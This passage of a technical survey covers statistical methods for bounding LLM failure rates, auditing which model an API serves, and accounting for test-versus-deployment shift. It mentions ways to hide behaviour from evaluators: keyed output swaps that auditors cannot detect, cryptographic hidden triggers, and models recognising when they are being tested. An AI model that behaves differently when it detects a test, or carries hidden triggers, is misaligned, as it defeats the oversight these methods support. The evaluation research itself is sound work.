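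Parulekar and Liu applied the score to Wu and Hilton's benchmark, using three small models, eight distributions of random inputs, and 256 rare target tokens. Their own method, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event might become six steps, each with probability 1/10. At each step, the method keeps the cases closest to failure, copies them, and varies the copies at random. It runs on simulated internal activations instead of real inputs, so its estimates can be biased if the simulated activations don't match real ones.

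With α = 1.5, multilevel splitting beat an older method from Wu and Hilton on two of the models and roughly tied on the third. With α = 2, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate and the score penalized underestimates more. Two of Wu and Hilton's importance-weighting methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they found no input that produced them.

The reference rates in this benchmark come from about 4.3 billion random inputs, in which a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times. The standard error of that token's reference rate is therefore about 48% of its value, so part of the measured error on the rarest tokens is noise in the reference. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not safety certificates.

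### Adding up harmful branches

Token probabilities can also give a lower bound that holds with certainty rather than with 95% confidence. All possible responses to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities on the path to it.

Nazeri and colleagues search this tree for harmful partial responses. They assume that an oracle (a classifier, a keyword list or a person) correctly judges whether a partial response is harmful, and that a harmful response stays harmful whatever follows. When the search finds a harmful partial response, it adds that response's probability to a running total and stops exploring the branch. This prevents double counting, so the total can't exceed the true failure rate.

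For example, a harmful opening of three tokens with probabilities 0.001, 0.2 and 0.05 has probability 0.00001. A separate harmful branch with probability 0.000004 raises the lower bound to 0.000014.

The search uses the model's internal activations to choose which branches to explore. If the activations are a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful branches and the bound is lower, but still correct. The bound applies only to the sampling settings used in the calculation.

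Nazeri and colleagues allowed the search and plain sampling 1,000 generated tokens each. The table gives their results at a temperature of 1.0, with the search limited to the ten most probable tokens at each step.

| Request and model | 95% Clopper–Pearson interval | Lower bound from the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Making an explosive for peaceful use, Phi-4 | 0% to 26% | 1 in 44 trillion |
| Making an explosive for a bomb, Llama-3.2-3B | 0% to 5.2% | 1 in 2.4 million |
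| Breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, Llama-3.2-3B | 0% to 9.2% | 1 in 1.3 billion |
| Robbing a bank, Llama-3.2-3B | 0% to 10.2% | 1 in 55 million |

The comparison with plain sampling favors the search, because 1,000 tokens amount to only about 12 to 70 responses. Still, plain sampling would typically need millions of responses to find a failure that occurs once in 2.4 million. But a bound of one in 44 trillion, while it proves that the failure is possible, gives little reason to worry about it.

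How the oracle decides that a response is harmful matters more than how the bound is calculated. For the first three requests, the oracle counted a response as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. One response that counted as harmful in the Wi-Fi test warned that hacking is illegal and then named a package for network-related tasks. The bound is correct for the chance that the model produces a listed word, which may be far higher than the chance that it gives real help.

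The same search gives no useful upper bound. It can classify a partial response as harmful, but it can't classify one as harmless until the response is complete, because the next token could make it harmful. To lower the upper bound from 100%, the search therefore has to complete harmless responses and subtract their probabilities. With 128 tokens and ten choices for each, there are up to 10^128 responses. Even if every token had probability 0.9, the whole response would have a probability of only about 1 in 700,000. All of the unexplored probability could be harmful, so the search would have to complete nearly every likely response before the upper bound became small.

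An exception occurs when a few stock refusals have most of the probability. Suppose the evaluator lists complete, harmless responses whose probabilities add up to exactly 95%. The evaluator can then use the token probabilities to sample only from the other 5%. If n of those draws contain no failure, the upper bound on the failure probability is 5% of 3/n, or 0.15/n. This is importance weighting in which the draws can reach every remaining response and each has a known weight of 0.05.

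### Responses before the first failure

A developer who lets users regenerate answers may want to know how many responses a prompt can produce before an unsafe one appears. If each response is unsafe with probability 0.001, there is about a 90% chance that the first 105 responses are all safe.

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) predict a lower bound on how many responses to a new prompt it would take to get an unsafe one, without sampling any responses to that prompt. They borrow from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a trial. Similarly, an evaluator who stops after 50 safe responses knows only that the first unsafe response would come later.

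The evaluator first trains a model to predict the lower bound from a prompt's text. These predictions may be wrong, so the evaluator corrects them using a second set of prompts, a procedure called conformal calibration. Before sampling responses to each of these prompts, the evaluator randomly chooses the maximum number to sample.

Suppose the predicted bound for a prompt is 500. The evaluator can check it only if the chosen maximum is at least 500. If the chance of that was one in ten, an unsafe response before the 500th counts as ten errors, to make up for the nine times in ten when the evaluator couldn't check. The sum of the weighted errors divided by the number of prompts is an unbiased estimate of how often the predictions are too high. The evaluator then adjusts all the predictions together, choosing the highest set whose estimated error rate is at most 10%.

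This is importance weighting again, but the evaluator sets the sampling probabilities and so knows the coverage and the largest weight. Large weights still weaken the guarantee. With 10,000 calibration prompts, a target of 90% correct predictions, and 95% confidence in the calibration, the theorem guarantees that at least 65% of predictions will be correct if weights go up to 10, and at least 85% if no weight exceeds 1.

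The prompts must be independent draws from the same distribution, but the responses to a prompt need not be independent of each other. The guarantee therefore covers attackers who adjust each attempt after seeing the previous response, if calibration used the same kind of attack. Davidov and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.2 on a set of prompts that can lead to toxic text, and report that its bounds were more informative than those from simpler methods.

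The coverage is an average over prompts. If 10% of prompts produce an unsafe response on the first attempt and the rest never do, a lower bound of 1,000 attempts for every prompt has 90% coverage, although it is wrong for every one of the dangerous prompts. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to any particular prompt, even one with a very high predicted bound.

The sampling budget also limits how high the bounds can go. A prompt with a predicted bound of 500 and a weight of at most 10 must have at least a one-in-ten chance of receiving 500 responses, so it uses at least 50 responses on average. With a budget of ten responses per prompt and weights of up to 10, the bounds can't average more than 100 responses.

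## Unseen outputs, entropy and differences between models

Most of the properties discussed so far depend only on the distribution of a score assigned to each response. Evaluators also ask about the responses themselves: how many kinds of response the sample missed, how varied the model's output is, and whether two models give the same responses equally often.

### The probability of an unseen output

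Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 responses to a prompt that asks for a short answer, and 120 of the answers appear exactly once. The missing mass is the total probability of the answers that don't appear in the sample, which is also the chance that the next response will be a new answer. It depends on both the output distribution and which answers appeared.

I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised an estimate of the missing mass while working on the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War. It is U/n, where U is the number of outputs that appear exactly once among n draws. Here the estimate is 120/1,000, or 12%.

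*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) derives the estimate U/n by setting one response aside. The chance that this response differs from the other 999 is the missing mass of those 999. It differs from all of them exactly when its answer appears once in the full sample. If we record 1 when that happens and 0 otherwise, the record's expected value equals the expected missing mass of 999 responses. Averaging the records over every choice of response to set aside gives U/n.

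U/n is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average missing mass after n − 1 draws, which is Σ p(1 − p)^(n − 1), summed over all possible outputs. The average after n draws is Σ p(1 − p)^n. With three or more possible outputs, this is a polynomial of degree n + 1 in the output probabilities, so it has no unbiased estimator from n draws. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) shows that using U/n instead overestimates it by at most 1/n on average, which is only 0.1 percentage points in the example.

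An upper confidence bound has to allow for two kinds of chance variation:

- The missing mass can be above its own average. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a known result that it exceeds its average by e or more with probability at most exp(−e²n).
- U/n can be below its average. Changing one response changes U by at most 2, and McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result for quantities that no single draw can change much, then limits the probability of a shortfall of e or more to exp(−e²n/2).

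If each gets a 2.5% chance of error, the missing mass is at most U/n + 4.64/√n with 95% confidence. In the example, the bound is 12% plus 14.7 percentage points, or 26.7%.

That bound is loose. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is between 0.608/n and 0.617/n, which for 1,000 draws means a typical error of at most about 2.5 percentage points. An evaluator can get a much tighter bound by drawing another 1,000 responses and counting how many give answers absent from the first 1,000. Once the first sample is fixed, each new response has the same chance of giving an absent answer, and that chance is the missing mass, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies. If 120 of the new responses give absent answers, the one-sided upper bound is 13.8%.

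The estimate also works for a chosen kind of output. If six of the 120 answers that appeared once are harmful, the estimated chance that the next response will be a harmful answer not seen before is 0.6%.

When the missing mass is very small, the ratio between it and its estimate can remain uncertain however large the sample is. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator is consistent in this relative sense for every distribution.

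### The number of possible outputs

The number of possible outputs is certainly at least the number of different outputs in the sample, but the sample gives no upper bound without further assumptions. A model might draw one response in 100,000 at random from a set of a billion strings. A sample of 1,000 responses would miss the whole set 99% of the time, whether it held a billion strings or a trillion. The missing mass has an upper bound because rare outputs add little to it, but every possible output adds 1 to the count, however rare.

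An evaluator who knows that every possible output has probability at least q can bound the chance that a sample misses one. There are at most 1/q outputs, and n draws miss any given one with probability at most (1 − q)^n, so they miss at least one with probability at most (1 − q)^n/q. If q is 1%, 757 draws include every possible output with probability at least 95%. Estimating the number of possible outputs takes fewer draws. If q is 1/k, Hao and Orlitsky give the number of draws needed to estimate it to within a fraction e of k as roughly (k/log k) · log²(1/e), ignoring constant factors.

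This assumption rarely helps with free text. Unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, a language model gives every token some probability at every step, so every string is possible. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, note that Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and that users often sample 250 tokens for long responses. That makes about 10^1277 possible strings. The evaluator can calculate this number without sampling, but learns almost nothing from it about the model's behaviour.

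### Entropy

No estimator of entropy from a fixed number of draws is unbiased, but some are still accurate. The plug-in estimator uses the observed frequencies as p in the entropy formula −Σ p·log p. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a uniform choice among S outputs has an entropy of log S nats.

The plug-in estimate is too low on average because −p·log p is a concave function. Its second derivative is −1/p, and the variance of an observed frequency is p(1 − p)/n. To a first approximation, the bias for one output is half the product of the two, or −(1 − p)/(2n). Adding this up over S possible outputs gives a total bias of about

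−(S − 1)/(2n).

With 101 possible answers and 1,000 draws, the plug-in estimate of entropy is about 0.05 nats too low on average, and adding 0.05 removes most of the bias. This correction fails when there are more possible outputs than draws. A uniform choice among a million outputs has an entropy of 13.8 nats, but the plug-in estimate from 1,000 draws can't exceed log 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

The plug-in estimate needs considerably more than S draws to be reliable for every distribution on S outputs. Gregory and Paul Valiant showed in 2011 that the number of draws actually required is of the order of S/log S. Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2014), in *Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions*, and Yihong Wu and Pengkun Yang independently, then found the smallest worst-case mean squared error that any estimator can achieve. Ignoring constant factors, the two errors are:

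| Estimator | Worst-case mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Plug-in | S²/n² + (log S)²/n |
| Best possible | S²/(n·log n)² + (log S)²/n |

The best estimator is about as accurate with n draws as the plug-in estimator is with n log n draws. When the number of possible outputs, S, is one million, S/log S is about 72,000.

Rare outputs cause most of the plug-in estimate's bias, because the slope of −p·log p becomes infinite as p approaches 0. The optimal estimators treat them separately. *Minimax Optimal Estimators for Additive Scalar Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2018) describes a version that randomly splits the draws into two sets, using one to classify each output as rare or common and the other to compute the estimate. For common outputs, it adds a small correction to the plug-in value. For rare outputs, those with a frequency below roughly (log n)/n, it replaces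 −p·log p with a polynomial of degree about log n, as in Hao and Orlitsky's method, so the only bias comes from the polynomial's approximation error.

That difference is small because the polynomial only has to fit a very short interval. On an interval of length a, the best polynomial of degree L differs from −p·log p by about a/L². With a = (log n)/n and L = log n, the difference is about 1/(n·log n) per output, while the plug-in bias is about 1/n per output, which explains the extra factor of log n.

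The proof that fewer draws are not enough resembles the example of populations A and B in the discussion of pass@k. Two collections of rare outputs can have different entropies but probabilities with the same low moments, so they produce nearly the same samples.

A lower confidence bound on entropy doesn't require knowing S. Replacing one of n responses changes the plug-in estimate by at most (1 + log n)/n, and the estimate's average is never above the true entropy. By McDiarmid's inequality, subtracting 0.31 nats from the plug-in estimate from 1,000 draws gives a lower bound with 95% confidence for any distribution.

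An upper bound does depend on S. If 1,000 responses are all identical, other responses could still have a total probability of 0.3%, by the rule of three. If that probability is spread evenly over all 250-token strings in Llama 3's vocabulary, the entropy is about 8.8 nats, the same as for a uniform choice among nearly 7,000 responses. A valid upper bound usually cannot exclude an entropy this high.

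When S is known and not too large, sampling can give useful upper and lower bounds. When S is large, Hao and Orlitsky's estimator can reach high confidence with few extra draws, because most of the draws go towards reducing bias.

### Collision probability and grouping by meaning

The collision probability, the chance that two responses are identical, also measures how varied a model's responses are. Two draws are enough for an unbiased estimate, and the number needed for a given precision doesn't depend on how many responses are possible. An evaluator can split 1,000 responses into 500 separate pairs and count the matches. If 150 pairs match, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 26.0% to 34.2%. Comparing every response with every other gives a more precise estimate, but those pairs share responses, so the Clopper–Pearson interval no longer applies.

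The entropy is at least −log of the collision probability, so an upper limit of 34.2% on the collision probability means the entropy is at least 1.07 nats. It could be far higher. A uniform choice among four answers has a collision probability of 25% and an entropy of 1.39 nats. A model that gives one answer half the time and otherwise almost never repeats an answer has almost the same collision probability, but its entropy can be arbitrarily high.

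All these quantities depend on what counts as the same output. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are different strings with the same meaning. If 1,000 long responses are all different strings, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 100% and the estimated collision probability is 0, even if every response gives the same answer.

Grouping responses by meaning can reduce S from an enormous number to a few. Merging outputs never raises the entropy or the missing mass, and never lowers the collision probability. A lower bound on the entropy of the groups is therefore also a lower bound on the entropy of the original responses, but an upper bound on the groups' entropy doesn't limit how much the wording varies.

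The evaluator should choose the grouping rule before drawing the sample and apply it to each response separately. The group labels are then independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the methods above apply with S equal to the number of groups. If a judge model forms groups by comparing the sampled responses with each other, adding one response can change the groups of others, and the guarantees no longer follow. To estimate the collision probability, the judge can decide whether the two responses in each separate pair have the same meaning. The share of pairs judged equivalent is an unbiased estimate of how often the judge would call two random responses equivalent, though it doesn't correct the judge's mistakes.

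### Testing whether two distributions are the same

A developer may want to know whether a cheaper version of a model behaves like the original. Distribution testing covers two forms of this problem. In identity testing, the evaluator knows one distribution completely and draws samples from the other. In closeness testing, both are unknown and the evaluator samples from both. Both tests must distinguish equal distributions from those at least e apart in total variation distance.

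For a fixed chance of error, and ignoring constant factors, the numbers of draws required are:

- identity testing: √S/e²
- closeness testing: the larger of S^(2/3)/e^(4/3) and √S/e²

Siu-On Chan and colleagues proved the closeness result in 2014. Both numbers can be much smaller than S because deciding whether two distributions differ is easier than estimating every probability.

The square root comes from the birthday problem. Suppose the known distribution is uniform over S outputs and the unknown one is uniform over a random half of them, so the distance is ½. Until some output repeats, a sample from one looks just like a sample from the other, and repeats become likely only after about √S draws. Closeness testing can take more draws because the evaluator doesn't know which outputs are common, and repeats of common outputs can hide a difference among rare ones.

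The table gives these formulas for a distance of 0.1.

| Possible outputs | Identity | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 215,000 |
| 250-token strings (about 10^1277) | over 10^640 | over 10^852 |

A certificate in total variation distance is therefore possible for multiple-choice answers or a few groups of meanings, but not for free text. Real models concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of strings, which makes many differences easier to find but doesn't guarantee detection. Suppose a provider uses a secret key to divide all long responses at random into two halves, and serves only responses from one half, at twice their original probability. The total variation distance from the original model is about ½. If responses are so varied that they never repeat, an auditor without the key sees nothing unusual, even if they can calculate every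 response's probability under the original model.

### Which model an API serves

Companies that sell access to a model through an API (an interface for other software) can save money by quantizing it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, or by serving a different model. Gao and colleagues tested for such changes by comparing responses from the API with responses from a trusted copy. To avoid relying on exact repeats, they measured the similarity of two responses by counting the positions at which both have the same token. Their statistic is

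(average similarity within the trusted sample) + (average similarity within the API sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples),

where each comparison uses two responses to the same prompt. Its expected value is a sum of squared differences, one for each combination of position and token, between the two models' probabilities of producing that token at that position. This is a polynomial of degree 2 in the output probabilities, so it has an unbiased estimator, while the total variation distance has none.

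Gao and colleagues drew ten responses to each of 25 prompts. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. Its power was 100% for an 8-bit version of Llama-3 70B but only 8% for an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B, barely above the false-alarm rate. In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints (each one model from one provider), and the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published.

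Auditors have since tried to use fewer responses and to detect substitution that affects only some requests. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) collect one API response to each of 100 prompts, and 100 responses per prompt from a trusted copy of the model. They score each response by how high the trusted copy ranks its tokens, then find the percentile of the API response's score among the trusted copy's scores for the same prompt. If the API serves the same model, every percentile is equally likely, so they test whether the 100 percentiles are uniformly distributed.

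*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model over time without a trusted copy. At a temperature of zero, most prompts always produce the same first token, but for a few prompts two tokens are practically tied and either can appear. A tiny change to the model can break the tie. The method finds such prompts, records 50 responses to each, and later checks whether the mix of first tokens has changed. Three new draws from an unchanged 50–50 tie all give the same token 25% of the time, so one prompt isn't enough, and the method averages the results over five.

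*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to allow for legitimate differences between providers in temperature, repetition penalty and default instructions, which are often undocumented. The method calculates how unlikely each response is under the trusted model, adjusts a single temperature to fit the whole batch, and counts the responses that are still very unlikely. It flags the provider if the count is higher than legitimate settings would usually produce.

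| Test | API responses per audit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | Median power of 77% against quantized or watermarked models |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | Average power of 39% against 4-bit Gemma-2-9B and 5% against the 8-bit version, over all shares of requests from 0 to 100% |
| Chauvin and colleagues | 15 | 90% chance of ranking a changed model above an unchanged one |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 | Power of 33%, 69%, 89% and 100% in four main settings where 10% of requests went to another model |

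These results aren't directly comparable, because the tests were run on different models and different changes. In Chauvin and colleagues' own comparison, Gao and colleagues' test had only a 61% chance of ranking the changed model higher at the same cost. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The provider confirmed one of them in its public change log.

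Allowing for honest variation reduces a test's power. When Mei and colleagues adjusted Gao's and Zhu's earlier tests to tolerate the same range of legitimate settings, neither detected 10% substitution in 200 requests. Mei and colleagues work for a company and were comparing their own method with rival methods they had adapted. But independent evidence also suggests that Gao and colleagues' test can be weak. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's power against quantized versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%.

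A failed test doesn't prove that a provider has swapped the model. In one audit, Zhu and colleagues applied Gao and colleagues' test to a Mistral model. The test flagged the model every time because the API left out the space at the start of each response. After they restored the space, the test flagged the model only 21% of the time.

### What a passed test rules out

A test can miss a large difference that its statistic doesn't measure. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. They never give the same response, so their total variation distance is 1. But both models produce "yes" half the time at each position, so Gao and colleagues' statistic has an expected value of zero, and more samples wouldn't help. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their statistic can distinguish any two different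 distributions if it counts only exact matches, but long responses so rarely match exactly that the test then has little power.

Zhu and colleagues' test has a similar limitation. Uniform percentiles imply equal distributions only if no two responses to a prompt have the same score, and an average of token ranks doesn't guarantee this. Chauvin and colleagues' method examines only the first token of each response to a few very short prompts.

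Even for differences that a statistic can detect, a passed test is strong evidence only if the test had high power. To rule out a particular difference with 95% confidence, the test must have at least 95% power against it. Mei and colleagues' results for short responses from an API that claims to serve Qwen3.8-27B illustrate this:

| Substitute model | Share of requests | Requests in the audit | Power |
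|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10% | 200 | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 10% | 200 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25% | 400 | 96% |

A passed audit of 200 requests rules out a provider sending 10% of requests to the DeepSeek model. But a provider who sends 10% of requests to Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the same model, would pass 67% of the time. For long responses from another deployment of Qwen3.6-27B, the audit's power never exceeded 7%, even with 25% substitution and 400 requests.

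All of these tests compare distributions, so random variation between responses can hide a difference. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts them with verification that uses a shared sampling seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. This requires more cooperation from the provider, but an auditor who has the seed and the weights can rerun a request and compare the tokens directly, allowing for small numerical differences between machines.

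Without such access, an evaluator can still certify that two models agree on a particular measure. If neither model gives a harmful response in 10,000 independent draws, their rates of harmful responses differ by at most 0.037 percentage points with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible strings. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any event, including events no one has thought to measure.

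## Risk when real use differs from the test

A confidence bound applies only to the distribution that the test prompts came from. Suppose a model fails on 4% of medical questions and 0.5% of all other questions. If 10% of the test questions are medical, the failure rate for the test distribution is 0.85%. An evaluator who draws 10,000 questions and sees 85 failures gets a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.68% to 1.05%. But if half of real users' questions are medical, the model fails on 2.25% of all users' questions. Drawing more test questions would only narrow the interval around 0.85%.

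To apply a test result to real use, the evaluator has to limit how far the two distributions can differ. Suppose 1,000 test questions produce no failures, so the upper bound on the test failure rate is 0.30%. The failure rate in real use can differ from the test rate by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. In this example that distance is 0.4, so the bound for real use is 40.3%, which is too high to be useful. Limiting the ratio of question frequencies gives a much lower bound. If no question is more than M times as common in real use as in the test, the failure rate in real use is at most M times the test rate. Here medical questions are five times as common in real use and other questions are rarer, so M is 5 and the bound is 1.5%.

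Both calculations assume that the medical questions in the test resemble those in real use, and likewise for the other questions. They also assume the model responds to a given question the same way in both settings.

### Weighting the test prompts

An evaluator who knows how the two distributions differ can use importance weighting, described earlier for rare failures, on prompts instead of responses. Let q(x) and p(x) be the probabilities of prompt x in the test and in real use. The evaluator draws prompts from q, multiplies each score by the weight p(x)/q(x), and averages the results to estimate the average score in real use. In the example, each medical failure counts as 5 failures and every other failure as 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The expected value of the estimate is 0.1 × 4% × 5 + 0.9 × 0.5% × 0.56, or about 2.25%.

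As with responses, the estimate is unbiased if the test can include every prompt that occurs in real use, but large weights make it noisy. For scores between 0 and 1, the variance of one weighted score is at most the average squared weight. Because the weights average 1 under q, the average squared weight equals 1 + χ², where

χ² = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x) − 1)²

is the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical. By Chebyshev's inequality, (1 + χ²)/(e²·d) draws are enough for the estimate to be within e of the true average with probability at least 1 − d. As a rule of thumb, n weighted draws are worth n/(1 + χ²) draws from real use, a figure known as the effective sample size. The table shows what happens if half of real questions are medical.

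| Medical share of the test | Largest weight | 1 + χ² | Effective size of 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 5 | 2.8 | 3,600 |
| 1% | 50 | 25 | 396 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 250 | 40 |

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) uses 1 + χ² in both a sufficient and a necessary condition on the number of draws. Total variation distance is a poor guide to the number of draws needed. It is 0.49 in the third row and 0.499 in the fourth, although the fourth needs ten times as many. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, also found that chi-squared divergence gives a sharper minimum sample size than total variation does.

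Finding the weights is the harder problem. Evaluators can calculate the weight of a response from the token probabilities of two models, but they can't calculate the probability that a user will type a particular prompt. They can instead weight broad categories, as in the medical example, or learn the weights from samples of test prompts and real-use prompts. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that if learned weights reproduce the real-use averages of some chosen features, they also give the correct real-use average for any score that is a weighted sum of those features. Weights that match the topic and length of prompts could still give the wrong failure rate if failures depend on the user's age.

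### Several kinds of use at once

A developer may sell one model to banks, schools and hospitals, and want to know its failure rate in each. Wu and colleagues call these settings environments and treat each of the m environments as a known distribution over test items. They aim to estimate all m failure rates so that, with probability at least 1 − d, every estimate is within e of the true rate.

If the environments have nothing in common, this takes on the order of m/e² samples. In the proof, each environment is a single question. The model's chance of failing each question is independently set slightly above or slightly below ½, so responses to one question give no information about the others. Determining whether the chance is above or below ½ takes on the order of 1/e² responses for each of the m questions. Finding only the highest failure rate is no easier, because any environment could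 have it.

When environments overlap, a single sample can serve all of them. The protocol has four steps:

1. Choose one proposal distribution q over prompts that is as close as possible to every environment.
2. Draw n prompts from q and record the model's loss (its score, with higher meaning worse) on each.
3. For each environment, multiply every loss by that environment's weight, p(x)/q(x).
4. Report the median of means of each environment's weighted losses, as for scores with no upper limit.

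The closeness in step 1 is the chi-squared radius, V. For any proposal, some environment has the largest chi-squared divergence from it, and V is the smallest value that the best proposal can give to this largest divergence. No environment's weighted losses then have a variance above 1 + V. With this limit on the variance, the total cost is on the order of

(1 + V) · log(m/d)/e².

If all the environments are identical, the evaluator can use their common distribution as the proposal, and V is 0. With 20 environments that share no prompts, V is 19. If the proposal is an even mixture, each environment has a weight of 20 on a twentieth of the draws, so the average squared weight is 400/20, or 20. No other proposal gives a smaller V, because every proposal gives some environment's prompts a total probability of at most 1/20. The evaluator then needs about as many draws as it would take to test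 the environments separately.

For cases in between, suppose each of 20 environments takes some of its prompts from a common pool and the rest from its own pool. The best proposal uses one set of draws from the common pool for all 20 environments and divides the remaining draws among the separate pools.

| Share of prompts from the common pool | V | Cost relative to identical environments |
|---|---|---|
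| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 19 | 20 |

These figures describe how the number of draws needed grows, not how many to collect. With e and d both 0.05 and the block size from the proof, a shared sample for 20 identical environments would take about 29,000 draws, while testing 20 environments separately takes about 27,000 by Hoeffding's inequality. The shared sample saves draws when many environments overlap. With 1,000 overlapping environments and V = 1, it takes about 120,000 draws, compared with 2.1 million for separate tests.

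Extra environments can require more queries even when V is small. Wu and colleagues construct families in which V is at most 1 but the evaluator still needs on the order of log(m)/e² queries. For infinite families, they choose a finite list of distributions such that every environment is within e/2 of one on the list in total variation distance, and the protocol estimates the failure rates for the list.

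### Whether the chi-squared price is unavoidable

Wu and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for evaluators who draw all their prompts from one proposal. Let S be the largest average squared weight across the environments, so that S is at least 1 + V. Such an evaluator needs on the order of S/e² draws if no weight exceeds a small constant times S/e.

The proof compares two models, one that fails on each prompt with probability slightly above ½ and one with probability slightly below. The gap between these probabilities is proportional to the prompt's weight. The models' failure rates in the hardest environment differ by 2e, but each draw provides evidence only on the order of e²/S. The limit on the weights keeps the failure probabilities between 0 and 1. A similar bound holds for evaluators who choose each prompt after seeing earlier results, under a similar condition on the prompts they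 tend to choose.

Some condition of this kind seems necessary. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up 1% of an environment's prompts but only one in a million of the proposal's, and the two distributions otherwise agree. Those prompts have a weight of 10,000, which raises 1 + χ² from 1 to about 101. But ignoring them completely causes an error of at most one percentage point, so an evaluator who can tolerate an error of ten points has no reason to draw a hundred times as many samples.

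Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, use a measure that is much less sensitive to such prompts. They show that in fairly general settings, accurate estimation takes roughly exp(KL) draws, where KL is the average logarithm of the weight under the target distribution. In this example, exp(KL) is only about 1.09. The chi-squared estimate of the required sample size can therefore be far too pessimistic when the largest weights fall on prompts that hardly matter, though not if the evaluation is about those prompts.

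The protocol also requires full knowledge of every environment's distribution, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. It gives no estimate for a use that isn't on the list.

### A failure condition that tests rarely meet

Weighting also fails if the evaluator doesn't know which prompts are dangerous and the test rarely includes them. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that was tested in very little snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region.

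Let e now be the probability that the dangerous condition occurs in one test draw, and let D be its probability in real use. When the condition holds, the model's average loss is higher by L. Otherwise the model behaves exactly like a safe one. All m test draws miss the condition with probability (1 − e)^m, and the two models' risks in real use differ by at least DL. By the two-point argument, any estimate of that risk has an expected error, for at least one of the two models, of at least

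(DL/4)(1 − e)^m.

Suppose the condition occurs in one in 100,000 test prompts but in 10% of real use, and the model always fails when it occurs and never otherwise. Then e = 0.00001, D = 0.1 and L = 1. After 10,000 test draws, the bound is 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023. If the condition were as rare in real use as in the test, the bound would be 10,000 times smaller.

About 90% of such tests contain no failure. After one of these, the evaluator would correctly report, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on at most 0.03% of prompts like those in the test. In real use, it fails on 10%. The evaluator would need about 300,000 test prompts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, but only 29 prompts from real use.

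Evaluators don't have to draw test prompts at random, so Srivastava also considers one who chooses each prompt after seeing the earlier responses. In this version, a random rule marks each possible prompt as dangerous with probability e. However cleverly the evaluator chooses, m prompts include a marked one with probability at most m·e. The lower bound on the expected error is

(eL/4)(1 − m·e).

This bound has e where the other has D, so in the example it is only about 0.000002. It holds only if real use covers far more prompts than the evaluator can try, since otherwise the evaluator could check them all. A random rule marks about the same share of prompts everywhere, including in real use, so the hidden failures are rare there too. The adaptive result therefore doesn't show that a common failure can stay hidden from someone who looks for it. In the car example, an evaluator who thinks of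 snow can test the car in snow.

Srivastava uses cryptography to obtain a large gap against adaptive evaluators. Under standard assumptions, real users who hold a secret key could trigger failures on every prompt, but no efficient evaluator could find those failures without the key or access to the trigger calculation.

### What the argument assumes

Srivastava assumes the gap between e and D but doesn't measure it in any real model. The theorems concern worst-case models and, as Srivastava acknowledges, don't imply that typical trained models have such hidden conditions. The self-driving example makes a gap plausible, but its size for a particular model and test has to be measured.

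There is good evidence that tests and real use look different. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, showed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier conversations and tasks, and asked it whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real use. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

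If a model failed only when a prompt looked real, e would be at most 1.1% and D would be about 95%. At e = 1.1%, about 270 test prompts would have a 95% chance of including at least one that looked real. At e = 0, no number of test prompts would be enough. But the measured gap is in how the records look, not in how often the model fails, and a model that can recognise a test may still behave the same way in it as in real use.

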